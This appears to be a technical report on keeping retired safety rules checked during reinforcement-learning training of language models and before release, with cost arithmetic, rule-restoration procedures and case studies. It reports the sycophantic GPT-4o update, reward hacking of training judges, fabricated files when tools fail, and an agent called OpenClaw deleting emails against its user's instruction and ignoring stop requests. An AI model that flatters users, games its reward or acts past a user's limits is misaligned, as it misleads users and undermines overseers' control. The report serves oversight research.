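In a log of 1,275 reviews, 269 (21%) had mixed results. That alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a policy with a constant 97% success rate on every prompt would fail at least one of eight attempts in about 22% of reviews.

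An experiment with delayed review gives better evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, the team reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They measured the share of prompts on which all 16 test rollouts were correct. When the delayed review began, this share was lower for the delayed prompts than for the promptly reviewed ones, and the gap grew with the delay. With a delay of 20 steps, the share improved once review began. Lucky selection can't explain the gap because both branches used the same prompts.

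The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks for different kinds and amounts of review.

| Training | Prompts spent on review | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without review | None | 60.25% |
| ReMind | 1% | 62.98% |
| ReMind | 2% | 64.06% |
| ReMind | 4% | 63.19% |
| ReMind | 10% | 62.83% |
| Random prompts seen earlier | 2% | 62.92% |
| Random mastered prompts | 2% | 62.40% |

ReMind used 2% of prompts for review and scored 3.81 points higher than GRPO. Three further ReMind runs scored between 64.16% and 64.21%, but the GRPO baseline comes from a single run. Reviewing random earlier prompts produced a gain of 2.67 points, so most of the improvement came from revisiting old material rather than from choosing which prompts to review.

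Devoting 4% or 10% to review brought no further gain, possibly because it displaced new prompts. But these results measure overall accuracy, and a developer protecting a safety rule might accept slightly lower accuracy for more frequent checks.

Prompts that passed one review didn't always stay mastered. Of those that had left the queue by step 200, the ReMind model later failed 11.5% on a test that required all 16 rollouts to be correct. The GRPO model failed 15.3%, although the comparison favours ReMind because its own policy had already passed these prompts. Returning such prompts to the queue at random, within the same 2% budget, didn't improve average accuracy.

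To use this scheme for retired rules, a developer would have to store each prompt with the rule it tests and score the rule whenever the prompt comes up for review. The rule itself should never leave the queue.

Correction would also be weaker than in ReMind, where the same reward applies to every prompt. If a retired rule affects the reward on only 2% of prompts, its average penalty is 0.02 × w, so w would have to be more than 50 times the gain from a violation to outweigh it. Review at this rate can detect violations and may correct slow drift, but it can't stop a policy from breaking the rule when doing so yields more reward on average.

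### Random removal in Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes criteria at random and lets them return, to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score higher with the training judge without writing better responses. At each step, the method draws a new random subset of at least three of each prompt's criteria. It scores all of the prompt's rollouts on that subset, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

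The policy still satisfied most criteria even when half of them were missing at any given time. Late in training, an 8-billion-parameter model earned 97.6% of the full marks on medical prompts, compared with 98.0% when every criterion counted. On science prompts, it earned 95.7%, compared with 94.8%.

A stronger judge not used in training also scored answers to new questions. Dropping half the criteria raised the judge's scores for these answers by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The medical gain may be noise, because two 4-billion-parameter runs with the same dropout setting differed by 3.1 points. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria lowered the score by 0.5 points compared with training on the full rubric.

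These results don't show that permanent retirement is safe. If a rule applies to all 256 prompts in a batch and the dropout rate is 50%, the rule still counts on about 128 of them at every step. Training therefore soon penalises a violation that becomes more common, which it would never do if the rule were deleted. A lower dropout rate is safer for a rule that conflicts with the task, because at 50% the rule counts in only half of the groups, which is the break-even point in the earlier example with standardised rewards.

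Yang and colleagues also tested dropping similar criteria together. If two criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently half the time, both are absent only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises this to 50% and never leaves a single copy to reward a policy that exploits the requirement. A developer trying to preserve a safety behaviour should instead drop overlapping rules independently, so that at least one usually remains.

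Rubric Dropout, as tested, doesn't reduce the amount of judging, because one call grades every criterion, including those left out of the reward. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the dropout rate to zero for criteria that must never be dropped, but they didn't test this.

### Sorting the rules

The choice among these arrangements depends on how much harm a violation would do, how often the triggering situation arises, and whether the current objective rewards violations. A developer can estimate that reward by instructing the model to break the rule, as in the earlier test. The table applies these considerations to the kinds of rules discussed so far. Its treatments are inferences, since none of the experiments compared them on safety rules.

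| Rule | Harm | Triggering situation | Reward for violations | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give no instructions for making weapons | Very severe | Rare in ordinary training | Usually none | Permanent, with prompts that request such instructions |
| Don't delete files without permission | Severe | Common for coding agents | Possible, if deletion shortens the task | Permanent, with a weight above the gain |
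| Answer in the language of the question | Mild | Common in multilingual training | Often positive | Enforce on most prompts while the conflict lasts |
| Don't fabricate a file when a tool fails | Moderate | Rare if tools are reliable | Depends on the final check | Review with failing tools, or enforce if violations pay |
| Keep a polite tone | Mild | Almost every response | Usually none | Review on ordinary prompts |

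A rule meant to prevent severe harm should stay in force even when the model has a good record of following it. A model may have passed every check on a weapons rule for a thousand training steps, yet the harm from a missed violation could far outweigh the compute saved by ending the checks. But making the rule permanent isn't enough if no training prompt tests it.

The developer should repeat this sorting whenever the reward changes. A tone rule that needed only occasional review may need full enforcement after the developer introduces a reward model that scores blunt replies higher.

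### A judging budget

Suppose a developer has 40 rules, a batch of 256 prompts with eight rollouts each, and a judge that makes a separate call for every rule. Judging every rollout against every rule takes 256 × 8 × 40 = 81,920 calls a step. The developer decides to enforce 12 rules fully and considers several ways to handle the other 28.

| Treatment of the other 28 rules | Judge calls per step | Share of full judging |
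|---|---|---|
| Enforce on every prompt | 81,920 | 100% |
| Enforce on a random half of the prompts | 53,248 | 65% |
| Review all 28 on the same five prompts | 25,696 | 31% |
| Review one rule on each of five targeted prompts | 24,616 | 30% |
| Delete | 24,576 | 30% |

Reviewing all 28 rules on five prompts, about 2% of the batch, adds only 1,120 calls to the 24,576 needed for the enforced rules. Deleting the retired rules would save little more than those 1,120 calls.

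The saving is smaller if the judge can assess all 40 rules in one call, as in Rubric Dropout. Full judging then takes 2,048 calls, and a shorter list reduces the text in each call but not the number of calls. But long lists can make a judge less reliable, and *RubricEM* puts only about 8 to 15 criteria in a call. With at most 12 rules per call, full judging takes 8,192 calls. Enforcing 12 rules while reviewing the other 28 takes 2,168 calls, or 26% as many.

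Review can also run in the background if its verdicts only go into a log. In AMARIS, analysing the responses and revising the rubric in parallel with training added about 5% to the total time, compared with 92% when training had to wait for these steps to finish.

Checking forty rollouts per step is enough to catch frequent violations fairly soon. If the rollouts are independent and the judge is accurate, the chance of seeing at least one violation in a step is 1 − (1 − q)^40, where q is the violation rate. At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 33%, and the developer would wait about three steps on average to catch a violation. At 0.1%, the chance is about 4% and the average wait is about 26 steps.

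Rare triggers make the wait much longer. Suppose one ordinary prompt in 1,000 creates an opportunity to break a rule, and the policy breaks it half the time when it can. The overall violation rate is 0.05%, so the formula gives a 2% chance of catching a violation at each step. But the eight rollouts for each prompt share the same situation, so a step can catch a violation only if one of its five prompts contains the trigger. The chance of that is only 0.5%, which makes the average wait about 200 steps, as long as a whole Dynalize run. Eight rollouts of a single prompt written to include the trigger would have a 99.6% chance of catching a violation.

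With five targeted prompts per step, each testing one retired rule, every retired rule is tested about once every six steps. If the policy breaks a rule in 10% of targeted rollouts, one test has a 57% chance of catching a violation. Severe rules should be tested more often than mild ones.

Qin and colleagues warn that repeatedly reviewing a narrow set of prompts could lead to overfitting. The developer should therefore use some prompts to correct the policy and keep others out of training to check for violations that the familiar prompts miss.

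### Restoring a rule

Once review finds a violation, the developer has to decide whether and how to restore the rule. The experiments support parts of the following procedure, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | Procedure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| When to restore | After one confirmed violation of a severe rule, or when violations of a mild rule exceed a set limit | Inferred |
| Whether to roll back | Continue training if some rollouts still comply; otherwise roll back or elicit compliance | Evidence from reasoning and rubric tasks, extended to rules by inference |
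| How long to keep the rule | Until it has a longer clean record than before its retirement | Evidence that one pass is not enough; the length is inferred |
| When to make it permanent | At the second restoration, or at the first if the harm is severe | Inferred, partly from optimisation theory |
| What to record | Every retirement, violation and restoration, with the reasons | Evidence from rubric revision |

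A person or a second judge should confirm a severe violation before the developer changes the training run. Checking 40 rollouts against 28 rules produces 1,120 verdicts per step, so a judge that wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time would raise about 11 false alarms at each step.

For a mild rule with a limit of 1%, the developer could pool the last 200 review rollouts and restore the rule if six or more break it. If the rollouts are independent, a policy exactly at the limit would trigger restoration less than 2% of the time, while one with a 5% violation rate would trigger it about 94% of the time. An unnecessary restoration would add little judging, only 2.5% of the full amount. The developer should also restore a rule, without waiting for violations, if a new reward begins to favour breaking it.

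#### Continuing or rolling back

Continuing training from the current checkpoint preserves what the model has learned since the rule was retired. This works best when some rollouts still comply, because the restored rule then gives compliant rollouts a higher advantage than violating ones. In ReMind, 65 prompts that had failed a review later passed a review and left the queue.

If all eight rollouts break the rule, restoring the penalty lowers every reward equally and changes nothing. A policy that complies only 1% of the time produces a mixed group about 8% of the time, so recovery could be very slow. Shen and colleagues saw this problem on the puzzle that replaces digits with letters. The model stopped producing correct answers to prompts it had solved earlier, and training largely stalled within 150 steps.

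The developer can then roll back to a checkpoint from before the violations, or get compliant responses another way, such as from stored examples or by putting the rule in the prompt. *RuACT* tested prompting on criteria that every sampled response had failed, and compliance rose from 1.1% to 91.3%. It then trains the model to respond in a similar way without seeing the criterion. After training, the model met 42.9% of the initially out-of-reach criteria at least once in eight attempts without the criterion in the prompt, compared with 35.0% under GRPO. Because many criteria remained unmet, rolling back is the safer choice for a severe rule.

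Rolling back also makes sense if training has rewarded a severe violation for many steps, since this may have weakened the model's compliance with other rules too. The last checkpoint with a clean review isn't necessarily safe, because a model can easily break a rule without doing so in the 40 rollouts reviewed. The developer should test saved checkpoints with a larger set of targeted prompts and put the rule back before training resumes, since otherwise the same reward is likely to produce the same violations.

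#### Keeping the rule and recording its history

A restored rule shouldn't be retired again after just one group without violations. Liu and colleagues take a similar precaution in ARBOR. When its pool of criteria is full, a new criterion can replace an old one only if the old one has been used often enough for its statistics to stabilize.

The time between retirement and the violation also indicates how long to keep reviewing the rule frequently if the developer retires it again. If violations appeared 60 steps after the first retirement, 40 steps without one after the second would be weak evidence that they won't return, so the developer should plan on frequent reviews for well over 60 steps.

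A log of past changes helps prevent repeated reversals. AMARIS stores each change to the rubric with its reasons, and checks recent and related entries before making another. Wu and colleagues report that this memory reduced back-and-forth edits and raised accuracy on the hard science questions from 39.2% to 41.1%.

If a language model writes the rules, the log has to match them by meaning. Otherwise a rule could return under a new name without its history, as Dynalize's penalties for unrequested lectures appear to have done. SERPO gives duplicate criteria a single identifier and keeps the counters of existing criteria when it merges the pool, so a reworded criterion doesn't start again from zero.

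The developer can reasonably make a mild rule permanent the second time it is restored, because the limit on retirements described earlier stops the list from cycling. If all 28 rules outside the permanent core eventually became permanent, judging would again take 81,920 calls a step, and the developer would have learned that none of them could be safely retired under that training objective.

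## Checking retired rules before release

Reviews of retired rules during training catch some violations, but they can't show that the finished model follows all of those rules, because each review is small and training may continue after the last one. The developer therefore needs to test the final model separately on every retired rule before release.

### What the release test covers

Every retired rule stays in the pre-release test, however long ago it was retired, because the evidence that it was inactive came from a reward and checkpoint that have usually changed by release. The list of retired rules is also useful as a record of failures that the model once showed or that the developer had reason to expect.

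Testing retired rules takes few judge calls. Suppose the developer has the same 40 rules as before and tests each rule on one response to each of 300 prompts. That takes 12,000 judge calls, about 15% of the number needed to judge every rule in one training step. If the 12 rules that stayed in force get 3,000 prompts each instead, the total rises to 44,400 calls, or 54% of one step, though writing that many good prompts is a much bigger job.

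The developer should test the model in the form that users will get, with its system prompt, memory and tools, since any of these can affect whether it follows a rule. If the model fails, the developer should restore the rule, train further and repeat the whole test, because the extra training may have weakened something else.

### Keeping the test prompts separate

Review prompts can't also serve as the release test because the model has trained on them and may pass only because it has learned to handle those prompts. The release prompts should create the same temptation in new situations, for example with a different tool that fails in a different way.

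Repeated use also weakens a test, even if the model never trains on it. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints, each of which breaks a rule in 1% of its responses, and tests them all on the same 300 prompts. Each checkpoint has only about a 5% chance of passing with no violations. But if the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten passes, and a developer who releases that checkpoint will wrongly think it safer than the others. The developer can avoid this error by choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and testing it with another, unused set. The developer can then add any prompts that expose a failure to the review set and write new ones to replace them.

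The scoring method should also be independent. If the same judge supplies the training reward and scores the release test, the model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the test will repeat them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

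The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff assessed it on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

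The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and nobody had deleted a rule. The reward still included the signal that restrained sycophancy, but other influences had outweighed that signal.

Tests of single changes can miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.3, and each of three changes raises it by 0.12. With any one change, the net penalty for flattery is 0.18, and with any two it is 0.06. With all three, flattery earns a net gain of 0.06, so training starts to reinforce it. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the gain from a violation, Δ, now exceeds the rule's weight, w. The release test therefore has to include rules that are still in force as well as retired ones.

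#### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of the release process.

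Managers then had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and they launched the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to the same account, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had just added those ratings to the reward. A model that learns to win approval by flattery should therefore do well on such a test. The testers' doubts depended less on the reward, although they were vague and came from few people.

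The company monitored early use for two days after the rollout. By Sunday, 27 April, the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the company still had that version, whose behaviour was more balanced, it could remove the problem without waiting for new training.

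#### Promised changes and criticism

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch. It would block a launch based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B results looked good. It also planned to broaden its offline evaluations, let some users opt into an early trial, and announce even subtle updates.

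Outside critics objected that sycophancy was a likely failure and not hard to test for. They also pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, did promise to revise how the company uses feedback and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might reduce the incentive to flatter users, but only if the company can measure long-term satisfaction well.

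Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that readers often can't tell whether a developer has an evaluation for a given behaviour in its published rules. He proposes that developers report an evaluation for every such behaviour or explain why there is none. Under this proposal, OpenAI would have had to explain in April 2025 why it had no test for sycophancy. Developers could apply the same requirement to retired rules, either testing each one or explaining in writing why they didn't.

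#### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another rollback on 6 June 2025. The company withdrew an o4-mini update less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The update was meant to improve response length, so this was again a side effect of a change made for another purpose, although the company gave no cause. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to increase users' isolation or emotional reliance on the model. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

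In March 2026 the company published a broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. Each prompt has a short note on what compliance means in that case. A judge model scores each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7.

| Model | Compliant responses |
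|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models did better than GPT-4o, partly because the Spec had changed since GPT-4o's training. But a good overall score isn't enough to justify releasing a model. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on about 12 fewer prompts than the older GPT-5 Thinking. That small gap could be due to chance, or it could be the net result of a serious loss on one clause and gains on others.

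The suite has between two and three prompts per clause, and even three clean responses are consistent with a violation rate as high as 63%. The prompts are simple, everyday requests without adversarial tricks. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and note that the company has more detailed evaluations for particular problems. The suite is a good model for the breadth of a release test, but testing a severe rule takes far more prompts, including ones that tempt the system more strongly to break it.

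### A rule lost at run time

A model can also stop following a rule after release, even though its parameters stay the same. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway and kept going after she told it several times to stop.

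Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced Yue's explanation on his blog. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which shortens an agent's context when it grows too long. The instruction disappeared during compaction.

The explanation is Yue's own and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted the agent's instructions to be proactive but might have missed some. Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher as saying the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

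The model may follow the instruction whenever it is in the context, so retraining is not the obvious remedy. The software could instead copy standing instructions into every shortened context, or block deletions until the user approves them. Release tests for a rule stated in the prompt need to be long enough to trigger compaction. The agent's clean record on Yue's small inbox didn't show that it would keep following the instruction after compaction, just as a clean record on easy training prompts doesn't show that a model will follow a rule on harder ones.

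### OpenAI's revision of its written rules

The earlier sections covered rules that a developer drops from training without changing its document. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI changed the document itself, reorganising its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, and style should now adapt to what people prefer.

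The revision to the Model Spec doesn't show what changed in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The company could delete a clause while a reward model still enforces it, or it could have stopped training on the clause long before deleting it.

#### The reasons for using broader principles

The main reason, given in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation. No list of detailed instructions can anticipate every request, and a fixed style rule may be wrong for a particular user.

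OpenAI had also explained in March that some clauses compensated for the limitations of weaker models. The Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations before stating an answer. Newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning, without needing the advice. In August 2026, OpenAI removed what it called outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning.

The rule to show work is close to the safest case of an inactive rule. If showing work helps the model reach correct answers, the reward for correct answers continues to encourage it, so the model gains nothing by breaking the rule. That would change if OpenAI started to reward very short answers.

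Principles may also cover the details of retired rules, because models can generalise, as they did from a few hundred refusals in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. A model that has learned to act with care might choose a suitable tone without a rule about tone. A shorter list of rules also has fewer conflicts and is easier for a judge to apply.

#### The reasons for keeping details

OpenAI itself gave many of the opposing arguments in March, writing that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". The Spec's rule against lying, for example, came with an explanation that when honesty conflicts with warmth, the model should be polite but not tell white lies. A more intelligent model can't work out the right trade-off from the two values alone, because people disagree about it. Specific rules also let users tell intended behaviour from a fault, and give evaluators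 something definite to measure.

The October revision keeps many specific rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of them remain as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection. One retained default is that the model should approach questions objectively and not guess what the user wants to hear, so OpenAI didn't leave sycophancy to the general values.

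However, the line between style and substance is not always clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the material removed as style guidance included "love humanity" and "be curious", which had been whole sections. He thinks they are more than style and that playing them down is a mistake, though he finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall. The GPT-4o case partly supports his worry about labeling such material as style, since some testers were concerned about the update's tone and style when the deeper problem was sycophancy.

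Mowshowitz also notes that the rule on controlling side effects moved from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they can. He regrets the change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A release test could check this by comparing how often the old and new models cause unwanted side effects on the same tasks.

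#### Testing whether principles cover the details

The first test needs no training. Evaluators take responses that people have already labelled as following or breaking a retired clause, and have a judge that sees only the new Spec rate them. If the judge's verdicts match the labels, the broader principles cover the retired clause's detail, at least for that judge. If they don't match, either the principles leave a gap or OpenAI now wants something different, and the evaluators have to find out which. Guo and Wolfe mention using their compliance notes in a similar way, to check whether a model interprets the Spec as intended without help.

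In the second test, the developer trains two copies of a model from one checkpoint, one on the values alone and the other on the values plus the retired details, then gives both the same new prompts. These should include conflicts between values, because easy cases won't show how the copies differ. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. The evaluators should also leave out requests that specify a style, since the user then wants the model to depart from the old rule.

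If the copy trained only on values does as well as the copy also trained on the detailed rules, across several seeds and again after later training, the details were probably unnecessary for that model. If it does worse on a few clauses, the developer can restore those and leave the rest out. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring new methods for teaching the values and will share results later. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, so publishing the principles is not evidence that they work.

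Either test requires a saved copy of the old clauses. Guo and Wolfe's prompts change along with the Spec, so prompts for a retired clause could disappear just when they become most useful, and so a developer should save a copy of the old tests whenever it revises its rules. Outsiders can help, because the Spec is free to reuse and its repository is public, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

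Chan warns that requiring developers to publish how well their models follow each rule may lead them to make rules vague or omit the hard ones. Continuing to report results on retired rules would make that easier to notice.

### A record for each retired rule

A release test can cover every retired rule only if the developer has kept track of them. Chan suggests that developers make a designated employee responsible for adherence to their rules and state how often they evaluate it. A record for each retired rule can list the responsible employee, the evaluation frequency, and the evidence for retiring the rule. The invented example below uses the earlier rule about missing data and assumes that the developer has fixed the final check so that a placeholder file no longer passes.

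| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text of the rule | If a tool returns no usable data, look for another source or report the problem. Do not create a substitute file. |
| Retired | Step 4,200, first retirement |
| Evidence of inactivity | No violations in 3,000 responses, each to a different prompt with a failing tool. The judge caught 90 of 100 planted violations, so the upper bound is about 0.11%. In three pairs of trial branches, violations did not rise after 200 steps without the rule. |
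| Objective at the time | Task reward, version 7. The final check opens every file and rejects placeholders. Deliberate violations scored 0.4 below compliant responses. |
| Related rule still in force | Report failed steps accurately. Repeat the trial branches before retiring it. |
| Review schedule | One prompt with a failing tool and eight rollouts every six steps. 300 unused prompts after each training stage, and another 300 before release. |
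| Restoration trigger | Three confirmed violations in the last 40 review rollouts, one in a release test, or any change to the reward or final check that lets violations score as well as compliant responses |
| Responsible person | The lead for agent training, by name. The head of evaluation keeps the release prompts and can block the release. |
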